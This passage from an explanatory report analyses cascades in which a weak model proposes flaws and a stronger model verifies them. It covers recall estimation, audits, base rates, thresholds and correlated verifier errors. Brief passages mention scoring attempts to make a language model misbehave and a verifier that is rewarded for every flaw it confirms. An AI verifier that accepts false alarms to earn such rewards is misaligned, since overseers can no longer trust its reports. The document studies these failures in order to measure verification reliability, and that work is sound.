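In the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The models judged whether each solution was correct or flawed. For flawed solutions, they also had to name the error the experts recorded, and a Claude model decided whether the two descriptions matched. The table gives the best score on each task.

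| Dataset | Origin of the errors | Judging correct or flawed (F1) | Naming the recorded error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | GPT-4's own mistakes | 0.94 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | GPT-4 drafts, mostly revised by experts | 0.80 | 69% |
| Modified TheoremQA | planted by GPT-4, checked by researchers | 0.87 | 87% |
| CELS Surgery (by sentence) | mistakes in model-written arguments | 0.94 | 82% |
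| CELS Lojban (by sentence) | mistakes in model-written arguments | 0.90 | 87% |

The last column gives the share of recorded errors that the model found, which is a kind of recall. This share can be much lower than the judging score suggests. On the science questions, GPT-4o judged solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 but was worse at naming the error. Similarly, a proposer may flag a flawed function for the wrong reason, and its recall then depends on whether the programmer counts that as a finding.

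Problems with the labels may account for some of the misses. On the science questions, Recchia and colleagues also showed o3 the correct solution next to the flawed one and asked it to identify the first error. Its answer matched the recorded error only 79% of the time, so the best model's 69% is closer to the highest realistic score than it looks.

The datasets are useful for comparing proposers on the same errors, but they can't show what share of all errors a proposer would find in new material. About half of the science solutions are flawed, compared with 1% of the functions in the running example, and the models judged one short solution at a time. The 325 buggy programs in Python650 are ones in which GPT-4 had failed to notice the bug, so GPT-4's recall on them would be close to zero by construction, and similar models might look worse than they are. The CELS datasets probably make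 models look better than they are. In the surgical arguments, both reviewers objected to 598 sentences, and the evaluation left out another 479 that only one reviewer objected to. Those 479 may include many of the errors that are hardest to see.

### Overlap between two proposers

The programmer can also learn something from two proposers without knowing any of the flaws in advance. Let N be the unknown number of flaws, A the number that one proposer finds, and B the number that the other finds. The proposers then find shares A/N and B/N. If every flaw is equally likely to be found and the searches are independent, the share that both find is the product of the two:

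overlap/N = (A/N) × (B/N)

Solving for N gives

N = (A × B) / overlap

*Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces this formula to Petersen, who used it to count fish in 1896, and Lincoln, who used it to count waterfowl in 1930. The method is called capture-recapture because biologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Mills applied the same formula to planted defects, which take the place of the marked animals.

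Suppose the weak model finds its 40 real flaws, a second proposer finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The formula gives an estimated total of 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. The proposers have found 50 different flaws between them, so the programmer would expect about 10 more, but there are actually 50 more.

The estimate is too low because some flaws are easier than others for both proposers to find. If the two had found flaws independently, they would have had 40% × 30% of the 100 flaws, or 12, in common. They have 20, and under the formula a larger overlap implies that fewer flaws remain, so the estimate is 12/20 of the true number. If the proposers instead specialized in different kinds of flaws, the estimate would be too high. An overlap of 6, for example, would give an estimate of 200.

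The usual measures of uncertainty do not reveal this problem. Webster and Kemp derive a more exact formula for the average number of missed items:

missed = (A − overlap + 1) × (B − overlap + 1) / (overlap − 2)

For the example it gives 12.8, with a standard deviation of 6.9. The true number, 50, is more than five standard deviations away. The derivation still assumes that all items are equally likely to be found, and more exact mathematics cannot correct for that. Webster and Kemp also warn against using the simple formula when one list contains the whole of the other, which could easily happen with two copies of one model. If all 30 of the second proposer's flaws were among the weak model's 40, the simple formula would give N = 40 and therefore no missed flaws.

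In a cascade, the programmer knows only which candidates the verifier accepted. If the verifier accepts 90% of the real flaws regardless of who proposed them, the three counts fall to 36, 27 and 18, and the estimate falls to 54. The estimate then includes only the flaws that the verifier would accept if someone proposed them.

The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how many flawed sentences the CELS reviewers missed. If all 479 surgical sentences that only one reviewer marked were truly flawed, and each reviewer had marked about half of the 479, the formula would predict roughly 96 more flawed sentences among the 1,306 that neither marked. Some of the 479 objections were probably mistaken, which would lower this number, but any flaws that were hard for both reviewers to spot would raise it.

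### Capture-recapture in software inspection

Software engineers have more experience with this method than AI researchers do. In a software inspection, several people separately read the same code or design document and list its defects. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* dates the method's introduction in this field to 1992. Early users at Bell Labs did not know the true number of defects, so they could only ask the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible.

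El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated inspections of a document with 30 defects. They tested six estimators in 48 settings, with 1,000 inspections in each. One estimator was Chapman's, which corrects the formula above for small samples. When two equally able inspectors faced 30 easy defects, its median estimate was 3% too low. When 10 of the 30 were hard to find, the median estimate was 20, which is 33% too low and equal to the number of easy defects. With 20 hard defects, it was 57% too low.

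They nevertheless recommend Chapman's estimator, because an organization mostly needs to decide whether to inspect again, and an inaccurate estimate can still lead to the right decision. In their example, inspectors have found 20 of 30 defects, and the organization wants at least 57% found. An estimate that is 20% too low puts the total at 24, and the document still passes, as it should. In the running example, the same threshold would lead to the wrong decision. The two proposers appear to have found 50 of 60 flaws, or 83%, so the program would pass even though they have found only half.

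Estimates of how many findings were missed improve with more inspectors. Briand and colleagues used data from experiments in which six to eight professionals at a NASA centre read requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects. They formed every possible smaller team and compared each team's estimate with the known total. The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no method met their standard of a median error within 20% and no extreme outliers. For larger teams, they recommend the jackknife, an estimator that allows defects to differ in difficulty. Other estimators of this type, developed by Chao, had median errors closer to zero but occasionally produced enormous overestimates. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies Chao's approach to deciding when to stop searching a collection of documents.

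It is unclear how well these results transfer. Walia and Carver (2008) argue in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects* that researchers had mostly tested the method on documents with a known number of defects, and that it needs testing on documents with naturally occurring defects before real use. Four language models may also be less varied than four people. Even with many proposers, an estimator can't account for flaws that none of them would ever find. If the other proposers also never find the 20 flaws that the weak model never finds, the estimate would stop at 80 even with a perfect correction for difficulty.

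### Auditing a random sample

An audit does not depend on what any proposer can find. The weak model left 9,800 functions unflagged, and 60 of them contain a flaw. Suppose a perfect auditor reads 980 randomly chosen unflagged functions and finds 6 flaws. Since the auditor read a tenth of the unflagged functions, the programmer multiplies the 6 flaws by ten and estimates that the weak model missed 60.

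The estimate is unbiased but imprecise. A count of 6 is compatible with an expected count of about 2.2 to 13.1, so the 95% interval for the number of missed flaws is roughly 22 to 131. Since the weak model found 40 flaws, its recall could be anywhere from 23% to 65%.

When flaws are rare, a precise estimate requires a large sample because the precision depends mainly on how many flaws the auditor finds. If the unflagged functions contained 600 flaws instead of 60, the same audit would find about 60 of them, and the interval would be roughly 460 to 770. An audit that finds no flaws does not rule out missed ones. With 30 missed flaws, a sample of 980 functions would contain none of them about 4% of the time.

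If the strong model does the audit at 20 units per function, reading 980 functions takes 19,600 units, more than the 14,000 that the whole cascade uses. The programmer can improve the estimate a little by sampling suspicious functions more heavily. Suppose the weak model can rank the functions it didn't flag, and the top fifth contain 40 of the 60 missed flaws. The strong model could read 490 functions from the top fifth and 490 from the rest, and each flaw it found would count as 4 in the first group and 16 in the second to correct for the uneven sampling. The standard error falls only from about 23 flaws to about 20, because each flaw found in the larger group still adds 16 to the estimate.

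In practice, the strong model will miss some flaws too. If it notices 70% of the flaws it reads, it will find about 4 in the sample instead of 6, and the estimate will fall to about 42. The programmer could correct for this by dividing by 0.7, but they would have to measure the 70% on planted or known flaws, which may be easier to notice than the ones the weak model missed. If the strong model noticed only 30% of the flaws the weak model missed, the uncorrected estimate would be 18 and the weak model's recall would appear to be 69%.

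False alarms, by contrast, make the estimate too high. If the auditor wrongly reported 1% of the sound functions in the sample, it would add about 10 false flaws to the 6 real ones, and the estimate would rise to about 160. So someone has to check every flaw the auditor reports. Checking 16 reports is manageable, but the person doing it has to be right about nearly all of them.

Having two auditors read the same sample separately gives some information about what each one misses. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) develops estimates for inspections where nobody recorded which defects both inspectors found, and notes that recording this should make the estimates more precise. The programmer should therefore keep each auditor's list, not just the combined one. Flaws that both auditors find hard to detect will still make the estimate too low, so it is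 better to choose a second auditor that works differently, such as a person who runs the functions on test inputs.

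## How reliably a stronger model can check a proposal

In the running example, the strong model accepts 90% of the weak model's proposals when the flaw is real and 5% when the function is sound. Whether a real model could do this depends partly on how specific the proposals are. If the proposal is "line 12 reads one element past the end of the list", the strong model can look at line 12 and work out how far the loop runs. If the proposal is only "this function looks wrong", the strong model has to search the function for a flaw.

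### Checking a flaw and certifying its absence

One example proves that a flaw exists, but a claim that there is no flaw covers every line and every possible input. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu et al., 2026) bases a test of mathematical ability on this difference. In the paper, a "witness" is proof of an error, such as a failing test or a wrong step in a calculation, that a checker can confirm from a small part of the answer. A confirmed witness means that the answer is wrong, but if nobody produces one, the answer may still be wrong.

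A counterexample is the clearest kind of witness. The claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n holds for every n from 0 to 39, so someone who tries the numbers in order needs 41 attempts to find the first exception. A checker who receives the proposal n = 40 only has to confirm that 40² + 40 + 41 = 1,681 = 41 × 41. Bad proposals are also easy to reject. For n = 20 the formula gives 461, and dividing by the eight primes below 22 confirms that 461 is prime. But rejecting n = 20 doesn't show that the claim is true.

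The strong model in a cascade checks only the candidates it is given. If it finds that line 12 of a function is fine, the function may still have a flaw in line 30, so a rejected candidate doesn't show that the function is sound.

A vague critique, such as "the second half of this proof isn't rigorous", leaves the checker to guess what the critic meant, and the checker may find a real gap that the critic never noticed. Marro and colleagues count an objection as failed if the answer is wrong for a different reason from the one stated. That rule is fair for scoring the critic, but in a cascade it would discard a real flaw. A more lenient rule would keep the flaw, but the strong model would have found it by its own search, and in the running example it notices only 70% of flaws without a hint. If the weak model's proposals were all vague, end-to-end recall might therefore be 0.40 × 0.70 = 28%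 instead of 36%.

Missing considerations are harder to classify. Suppose a critic objects that a safety assessment of a new drug ignores its interaction with a common blood thinner. To confirm the omission, the checker has to search the whole assessment, but only for that one interaction, which is the kind of search that Fox and colleagues found models could do better. No single passage shows whether the omission matters, so the checker may have to redo part of the assessment to see if the conclusion changes. Checking this objection is probably still easier than thinking of it, but much harder than multiplying 41 by 41.

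Marro and colleagues also provide some evidence of how often wrong answers survive criticism. They looked for surviving answers to the same question that contradict each other, since at least one must be wrong if the question has a single answer. GPT-5.4 classified 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%) as incompatible. The rate was about 15 to 18% for pairs that included an answer from the old and weak GPT-3.5 Turbo, and at most 0.4% for pairs from the four strongest models. These rates could understate how often wrong answers survive, because two answers with the same mistake do not contradict each other.

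### A benchmark in which nearly every objection was valid

One result from the same benchmark seems to show that checking is far easier than answering. Eight models each wrote questions in 44 areas of mathematics and answered one another's questions. The model that wrote a question could object to an answer, and the models not involved in the dispute judged the objection. People decided the cases on which these judges disagreed. With GPT-5.4 as the reference, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 15.7% of the questions correctly, yet it agreed with the reference on 95.3% of critiques.

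Marro and colleagues conclude that a verifier doesn't need to be able to produce correct answers. However, nearly all the objections were valid. The judging models upheld 566, rejected 10 and passed 44 on to people. A judge that upheld every objection without reading it would have agreed with the models on 98% of the cases they settled, and would have been right on 91% of all the objections even if people had rejected all 44 passed to them.

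GPT-3.5 Turbo's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, suggests the same problem. A model that agrees with the reference on 95.3% of critiques and never correctly rejects one has an F1 score of 2 × 0.953 ÷ (1 + 0.953) = 0.976. Marro and colleagues report exactly this score for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the scores of the other seven models closely fit the same pattern. So the 95.3% agreement is almost no evidence about whether GPT-3.5 Turbo can recognize an invalid critique.

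They also found that the ranking of the eight models hardly changed when a weak model replaced the human adjudicators. That is reassuring about the benchmark, but it doesn't show how reliably a model can check objections either, because a weak model can reproduce most of the outcomes by upholding nearly every objection. A better test of checking would include many invalid objections and report the error rates for valid and invalid ones separately.

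### How precision depends on the base rate

A cascade is the opposite case, because most of what a weak proposer puts forward is false. Let b be the base rate, the share of candidates that are true. Let s be the verifier's sensitivity and f its false acceptance rate. Of all the candidates, a share b × s are true and accepted, and a share (1 − b) × f are false and accepted. Therefore

precision = (b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

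In the running example this is 0.2 × 0.9 ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.18 ÷ 0.22, or 82%. The formula is easier to use in terms of odds:

odds after checking = odds before checking × (s ÷ f)

The weak model's list has 40 real flaws and 160 false alarms, so the odds that a listed flaw is real are 1 to 4. The verifier accepts 90% of the real flaws (its sensitivity) and 5% of the false alarms (its false acceptance rate), which multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.05 = 18 and raises them to 4.5 to 1. A verifier improves precision only through this ratio. If it accepts true and false candidates at the same rate, the ratio is 1 and precision stays at the base rate.

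The table compares the example's verifier with one that accepts everything.

| Share of candidates that are true | Precision, example's verifier | Precision, accepting everything | Correct verdicts, example's verifier | Correct verdicts, accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 1% | 95% | 1% |
| 20% | 82% | 20% | 94% | 20% |
| 50% | 95% | 50% | 93% | 50% |
| 98% | 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 98% |

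In the last row, where the base rate is close to that of the benchmark by Marro and colleagues, accepting every proposal produces more correct verdicts than the example's verifier does. At a base rate of 20%, accepting every proposal would leave the programmer with 160 false alarms. The share of correct verdicts is therefore a poor way to choose a verifier unless the test has about the same base rate as the weak model's list.

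### Why rejecting more is not discriminating better

Many verifiers give each candidate a score and accept it if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold usually improves precision but also rejects more true candidates. The first three rows below show one verifier at three thresholds, applied to the 200 candidates in the running example. The fourth row shows a verifier that throws away half of its accepted candidates at random, and the fifth shows one that is better at telling true candidates from false ones.

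| Verifier | Sensitivity | False acceptance rate | Flaws confirmed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 95% | 10% | 38 | 16 | 70% |
| Original threshold | 90% | 5% | 36 | 8 | 82% |
| High threshold | 70% | 0.8% | 28 | 1 | 96% |
| Original threshold, then half discarded at random | 45% | 2.5% | 18 | 4 | 82% |
| More accurate verifier | 95% | 1% | 38 | 2 | 96% |

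Discarding half the candidates at random loses 18 real flaws and leaves precision at 82%, though it might look like an improvement to someone who counts only false alarms, because it halves them. The high threshold rejects 10 real flaws that the more accurate verifier accepts, but both have the same precision, so the programmer could not tell them apart by inspecting the accepted candidates.

In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), an AI agent wrote fixes for reported bugs, and a language model served as the verifier, estimating the probability that each fix was correct. With one attempt per bug and no verifier, the agent fixed 32.5% of the bugs. Discarding every fix with an estimate below 0.5 reduced this to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected almost a quarter of the correct fixes and there was no second attempt to use instead.

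Iyengar's planning method used no verifier for a single attempt, one with a lenient threshold for two attempts and one with a stricter threshold for four or more. If four of 16 proposed fixes for a bug are correct, wrongly rejecting one or two of them does little harm. A search for 100 separate flaws is more like the single-attempt case, because each flaw may appear only once on the weak model's list. High sensitivity therefore matters more in a cascade than in a system that has many chances to produce one good answer.

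The right threshold can also change with the proposer. Iyengar compared how 19 reward models, models trained to score answers, rated mathematical solutions from a small and a large version of Llama 3.1. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted wrong solutions from the large model more often than from the small one. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each version so that 90% of its correct solutions passed, only 9 of the 19 did, about as many as chance would produce. The large model's solutions had received higher scores overall, whether right or wrong. Someone who upgrades the proposer but keeps the old threshold may therefore accept more wrong proposals, even though the verifier separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before.

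### Error rates of real verifiers

Zhou and colleagues paired 15 models as generators and verifiers, and their results are the best evidence so far for the checking premise. They asked each verifier to judge complete solutions. Accepting a solution meant certifying that it had no error, which may be harder than checking one stated flaw. Verifiers accepted correct solutions more often when problems were easier, but their ability to detect wrong solutions had no clear relation to difficulty. Verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves, which probably explains the first result, since their own answers are more often wrong on hard problems.

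Verifiers that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking solutions, but the size of the benefit depended on how difficult the problems were. Zhou and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected, on which guessing scores 50%. On problems that the models solved 40 to 50% of the time, balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with the verifier's own problem-solving ability. On mathematics problems that they solved only 10 to 30% of the time, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65%. On the hardest natural-language reasoning problems, some verifiers did worse than guessing.

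A stronger verifier had the largest advantage on medium-difficulty problems with weak or medium generators. This favours a cascade, whose proposer is weak by design. The results are less encouraging for flaws that nearly every model finds difficult, where replacing the small Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as the verifier helped little. These models are now old, and the level at which accuracy stops rising may well be higher for current ones. Zhou and colleagues also tested some models that reason at length before answering. Problem difficulty affected these models' acceptance of correct solutions in the same way, but their detection of errors followed a different pattern.

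Fixed test programs can also be less reliable with strong proposers. Iyengar compared the results of a basic set of tests and a more thorough set on programs written by 17 models. The basic tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from the weak Vicuna-7B, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. The failures in a capable model's programs are apparently harder to trigger, so a limited set of tests misses more of them.

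Language models that judge whole answers can be much less accurate than the verifier in the running example. In data that Iyengar analysed, eight such judges examined Llama-3.1-70B's answers to competition-style mathematics problems. On average, a judge accepted 93% of the correct answers and 51% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 1.8, compared with 18 in the example. If the strong model had these error rates on the weak model's list, it would confirm 37 real flaws and accept 81 false alarms, a precision of 31%. Letting nine randomly chosen judges vote did not help, because most judges accepted many of the same wrong answers.

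These rates are too pessimistic to apply to every cascade. The judges had no stated flaw to test, and a precise claim about one line of code could be much easier to assess. But the example's 5% is an assumption about a particular kind of proposal, and anyone building a cascade has to measure the rate on false candidates that the weak model produces.

### Producing a right answer and selecting it

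Researchers call the difference between what a model can produce and what a verifier can pick out the generation-verification gap. Suppose a model makes many attempts at a problem and submits one. According to Iyengar, its chance of success is

chance that some attempt is right × chance of selecting a right attempt when there is one

On 128 mathematics problems, repeated sampling from Llama-3-8B eventually produced at least one right answer for 98% of the problems. Majority voting, which submits the most common answer, stayed near 43%, so it selected a right answer for fewer than half of the problems on which one was available. The overall success rate resembles the recall of a cascade, which is proposal recall multiplied by verifier sensitivity.

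Majority voting selects the most common answer without checking any of them. If 30 of 100 attempts reach the right answer and 45 reach the same wrong one, the vote selects the wrong one, and another thousand attempts will probably only make that outcome more certain. A verifier that could check the reasoning might choose the right answer even if only one attempt had reached it.

Weaver is a system for narrowing this gap. It combines scores from many imperfect judges and reward models, giving more weight to those it estimates to be more accurate. In the original experiments, Llama 3.3 70B wrote the candidate answers, and the judges and reward models had at most 70 billion parameters each. The answers Weaver selected were right 87.7% of the time on average across reasoning and mathematics tasks, similar to the 86.7% for OpenAI's o3-mini, which needed extensive additional training.

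The share of problems with at least one correct attempt can overstate a model's ability, especially on multiple-choice tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A model that guessed at random would almost certainly choose the right option at least once in 100 attempts. A perfect verifier could still select that lucky guess, but a real one has to evaluate the accompanying reasoning, which may be wrong or irrelevant.

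Iyengar also tested Weaver's combined scores on answers from Llama-3.1-70B. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the highest-scoring answer was right 86 to 93% of the time, depending on the number of attempts, compared with about 81% for answers selected by individual judges. On GPQA, the highest-scoring answer was right only about 43% of the time, slightly worse than the 46 to 49% achieved with a single call to one judge.

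More attempts cannot make up for false acceptances when a system has to submit one answer. If it chooses at random among the N attempts that the verifier has examined and accepted, Iyengar shows that its success rate on one problem is

precision × (1 − (1 − A)^N)

where A is the chance that the verifier accepts any given attempt. With the example's error rates and a 20% chance that an attempt is right, A is 0.22 and precision is 82%. One attempt succeeds 18% of the time and ten attempts succeed 75% of the time, but no number of attempts raises success above 82%.

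The running example has the opposite weakness, because most of the flaws it misses are lost before the check. Results on selecting one answer to a mathematics problem are therefore a poor guide to which stage of a search needs improvement.

### Two thresholds for a cheap check

If the strong check is reliable, it makes sense to save it for the cases where it matters most, because it uses more resources than the weak check. Kiyani and colleagues work out how to do this with the rule that rejects candidates the weak check scores low, accepts those it scores high and sends the rest to the strong check. They first assume that the weak check is calibrated, meaning that if it gives many candidates a score of 0.05, the strong check would accept 5% of them, and likewise for every other score.

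For a candidate with score w, the expected costs are then easy to write down.

- Rejecting it costs w × the cost of losing a true candidate.
- Accepting it costs (1 − w) × the cost of a false alarm.
- Escalating it costs the price of the expensive check.

The best policy chooses the option with the lowest expected loss at each score w. As w rises, the expected loss from rejecting increases and the expected loss from accepting decreases, while the loss from escalating stays the same. So it is best to reject below a lower threshold, accept above an upper one, and escalate in between. If the losses from mistakes are small enough, the two thresholds meet and escalating is never worthwhile.

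Suppose we assign a loss of 20 units to a check by the strong model, as before, 2,000 to a lost flaw and 200 to a false alarm. Rejecting has a lower expected loss than checking when 2,000 × w is less than 20, so the lower threshold is 1%. Accepting has a lower expected loss than checking when 200 × (1 − w) is less than 20, so the upper threshold is 90%. Now suppose the weak model scores the 10,000 functions as follows.

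| Score | Functions | Flaws among them | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 9,080 | 36 | reject |
| 5% | 900 | 45 | strong model checks |
| 95% | 20 | 19 | accept |

The strong model checks only 900 functions, which costs 18,000 units. But the rule discards 36 of the 100 flaws before the strong model can check them, even though the scores are perfectly calibrated and each decision is the cheapest one available. Kiyani and colleagues call such misses type-II errors. Because flaws are rare, a large group of functions can contain over a third of them even when each function is very unlikely to have one.

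To recover the 36 flaws, the strong model would have to read 9,080 more functions. This would take 181,600 units, or about 5,000 units per flaw if it noticed all of them. The extra reading is worthwhile only if missing a flaw does more than 5,000 units of harm, in which case the lower threshold would fall below 0.4%. The rule's reliability therefore depends on the estimate of that harm, which in security could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

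A weak model can be perfectly calibrated and still useless, as it would be in the example if it gave every function a score of 1%. Kiyani and colleagues therefore add that a weak model's scores should also be sharp, meaning that they are often close to 0 or 1.

A score can also be calibrated overall but far too low for one kind of function. For example, all 36 discarded flaws might be in 180 functions that handle simultaneous access to shared data, so that one in five of those functions is flawed. The score of 0.4% would still be right on average for the 9,080 functions, but 50 times too low for those 180. Checking calibration separately for different kinds of function would reveal the error, but only if someone thought of the relevant kind and had enough examples of it.

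Kiyani and colleagues also have an algorithm that doesn't assume calibration and adjusts its thresholds as results come in. Suppose it should accept at most 5% of wrong answers without an expensive check. Whenever the expensive check finds a wrong answer, the algorithm raises the upper threshold by 0.95 of a step if the answer's score was above it, and lowers it by 0.05 of a step if not. These adjustments balance when 5% of wrong answers score above the threshold. The algorithm only occasionally checks answers with high or low scores, so it gives those results more weight to make up for the answers it didn't check.

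For rare flaws, learning the lower threshold this way would be slow. If the strong model checked a random 1% of the 9,080 low-scoring functions, it would read about 91 per run and find a flaw in roughly one run out of three. The theory also assumes that the strong model's verdict is correct. If the strong model rejects a real flaw, the algorithm treats the rejection as correct and adjusts its thresholds accordingly.

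### A citation-checking cascade

In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) measured a cascade of this kind on invented and inaccurate citations. They cite an audit by the company GPTZero that found invented citations in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2025. Their benchmark has 2,526 bibliography entries, some genuine and others with one of 14 kinds of defect, such as a made-up title or another paper's list of authors.

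In the cascade, a rule-based program called bibtex-updater first compares each entry with bibliographic databases and marks it as verified, hallucinated or uncertain. Only the uncertain entries go to a language model, which can make up to five lookups. The three labels correspond to low, high and middle scores, respectively. A true finding here is that an entry is defective, so sensitivity is the share of defective entries the system flags, and the false acceptance rate is the share of genuine entries it flags.

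Kim and colleagues point out that precision looks much better on a benchmark where about half the entries are defective than it would at a conference, where they take 2% as a realistic rate of defective papers. The last column shows the precision at that 2% rate, calculated with the precision formula from their results on the development part of the benchmark.

| System | Sensitivity | False acceptance rate | Precision at a 2% base rate |
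|---|---|---|---|
| bibtex-updater alone | 82.0% | 5.1% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 alone | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1, free to call bibtex-updater | 98.0% | 47.0% | 4% |
| bibtex-updater, then GPT-5.1 on uncertain entries | 97.4% | 3.9% | 34% |

The cascade's precision is about 97% on the benchmark and 34% at the realistic rate. At that rate, 200 of every 10,000 citations are defective, and the cascade would flag about 195 of them along with 382 genuine ones. A person would still have to check every flag, but the cascade would raise far fewer false flags than GPT-5.1 with free use of the same program, which would wrongly flag about 4,600 citations. Some smaller models flagged more than 95% of all entries, so they caught nearly every defect but gave the reviewer no useful information.

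GPT-5.1 with database access did badly because it tended to flag an entry as soon as one search found no match. A database record with the right publication year can show that a citation's year is wrong, but no single record can show that a paper doesn't exist, and since every database is incomplete, one failed search is very weak evidence. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging an entry only if its details conflict with a record or if several databases all lack it. Checking a citation can thus involve both confirming a specific mismatch and certifying that something is absent, two tasks that a cascade should keep separate.

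The cascade kept its high sensitivity because bibtex-updater was rarely wrong when it gave a definite verdict. Used alone, with uncertain entries counted as genuine, it missed 18% of the defective ones. Among the entries on which it gave a definite verdict, it missed less than 1%. Almost all the defective entries it missed when used alone were therefore ones it had marked uncertain, and in the cascade those went to the language model. A weak model that overlooks a flaw in a program may give no such sign of uncertainty.

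The results may differ elsewhere for other reasons too. Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark and treat its results, and those of the cascade, as an upper bound. On a held-out part of the benchmark, the cascade's false acceptance rate rose to 5.8%, which would reduce precision at the 2% base rate to about 26% if sensitivity stayed the same. The language model reached a verdict on only about half of the uncertain entries, and the reported figures count the rest as defective, which raises sensitivity but also produces more false alarms.

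The results also depend on what counts as a true finding. A citation that gives the wrong conference for a real paper is inaccurate, but conferences haven't agreed on whether it is hallucinated. If flags on such citations count as false accusations, bibtex-updater alone ranks above the cascade. A programmer who builds a cascade for code has to make similar decisions, such as whether a flaw that no user could trigger counts as a true finding, before anyone can measure the verifier's sensitivity or false acceptance rate.

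## Errors that proposer and verifier share

Suppose one of the weak model's 160 false alarms is about a function that divides by a variable. The weak model claims the variable could be zero, but another part of the program guarantees that it never is. The strong model might accept this false alarm because it has the same blind spot and also misses the guarantee. Or it might be able to notice the guarantee when reading the program on its own, but it checks only the division because the weak model pointed there. It might also have an incentive to accept, such as a reward for every flaw it confirms.

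The programmer sees the same false alarm whatever the cause, but each cause needs a different remedy. To find the cause, they could have the strong model review the function without the proposal. If the model still reports that the variable could be zero, it has the blind spot too. If it finds the function sound, the proposal or the reward probably misled it, and a review with the proposal but without the reward would show which.

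### How correlation weakens a second check

*Agentic Security* works through an example, using assumed rates, in which 5% of attempts to make a language model misbehave succeed. A crude scorer detects 90% of the successes but also flags 30% of the failures, so only 14% of the flagged attempts are real successes. A second judge that accepts 85% of the real successes and 10% of the false alarms raises that share to 57% if its errors are independent of the scorer's. If the judge always agrees with the scorer, the share stays at 14%.

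The table extends the earlier calculation for the running example to cases where the strong model repeats the weak model's mistake on some of the 160 false alarms and judges the rest as before.

| False alarms on which the strong model repeats the mistake | False alarms accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 82% |
| 10% | 23 | 61% |
| 25% | 46 | 44% |
| 50% | 84 | 30% |
| 100% | 160 | 18% |

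If the strong model repeats just one in ten of the weak model's mistakes, it accepts nearly three times as many false alarms, because it makes so few mistakes of its own. Reducing its own mistakes then helps little. If it accepted only 1% of the remaining false alarms instead of 5%, precision would rise from 61% to just 67%.

Shared errors on real flaws do less harm, because the cascade loses the 60 unproposed flaws whether or not the verifier would have recognized them. A verifier similar to the weak model might slightly improve recall, since it is more likely to recognize the flaws that the weak model finds. Shared misses matter more when the strong model audits the unflagged functions or does its own search of the program.

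### Why repeated checks level off

One response to an unreliable verifier is to ask it several times and keep a candidate only if it accepts every time. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, models what this achieves when the verifier tends to repeat its mistakes. Each wrong answer has its own probability α of passing a check, and separate checks of the same answer are independent once α is fixed. Therefore

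share of wrong answers that pass k checks = average of α^k

If α is 0.3 for every wrong answer, only 0.24% of wrong answers pass five checks. If α is 1 for 30% of the wrong answers and 0 for the rest, the average is still 0.3, but the first check removes 70% of the wrong answers and later checks remove none. Han describes the range between these extremes by the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer, which is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

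The table uses Han's example with a correlation of 0.3. Half of the answers are correct before any checks, and the verifier never rejects a correct one. The last column, calculated from Han's formula, gives the chance that the latest check accepts a wrong answer that passed all the earlier ones.

| Checks | Wrong share of accepted answers if checks are independent | Wrong share with correlation 0.3 | Chance that the latest check accepts a surviving wrong answer |
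|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% | 30% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13% | 51% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% | 62% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% | 74% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% | 86% |

Reliability levels off because the early checks remove the wrong answers that are easy to reject, leaving the ones the verifier is most likely to accept again. Someone who measured the first check and assumed the checks were independent would underestimate the error rate after five checks by a factor of 20.

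If the verifier always accepts certain wrong answers, reliability has a limit below 100%. Suppose the strong model always accepts 16 of the 160 false alarms in the running example. Even if further checks removed the other 144 and kept all 36 confirmed flaws, precision would be only 36 ÷ 52, or 69%.

Finding out whether such a limit exists takes many verdicts. Han simulated two sets of 4,000 wrong answers. In the blind-spot set, the verifier always accepted a tenth of the answers. In the comparison set, it accepted a tenth of them 97% of the time. After 5 verdicts per answer the two sets looked nearly identical, since an answer with a 97% chance of passing has an 86% chance of passing five times in a row. Its chance of passing 50 times in a row is only 22%, and with 50 verdicts per answer Han's method correctly estimated a blind spot of 10% in one set and none in the other. But the difference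 hardly matters to a programmer who can run only five checks, because most of these wrong answers get through either way.

Measuring the correlation itself takes much less work and requires only two verdicts per wrong answer. If the verifier accepts 30% of wrong answers on a single check, it would accept the same wrong answer twice 9% of the time if its verdicts were independent. If it actually does so 15.3% of the time, the correlation is (0.153 − 0.09) ÷ (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.3. Han stresses that the wrong answers must come from the proposer being checked, not from planted errors.

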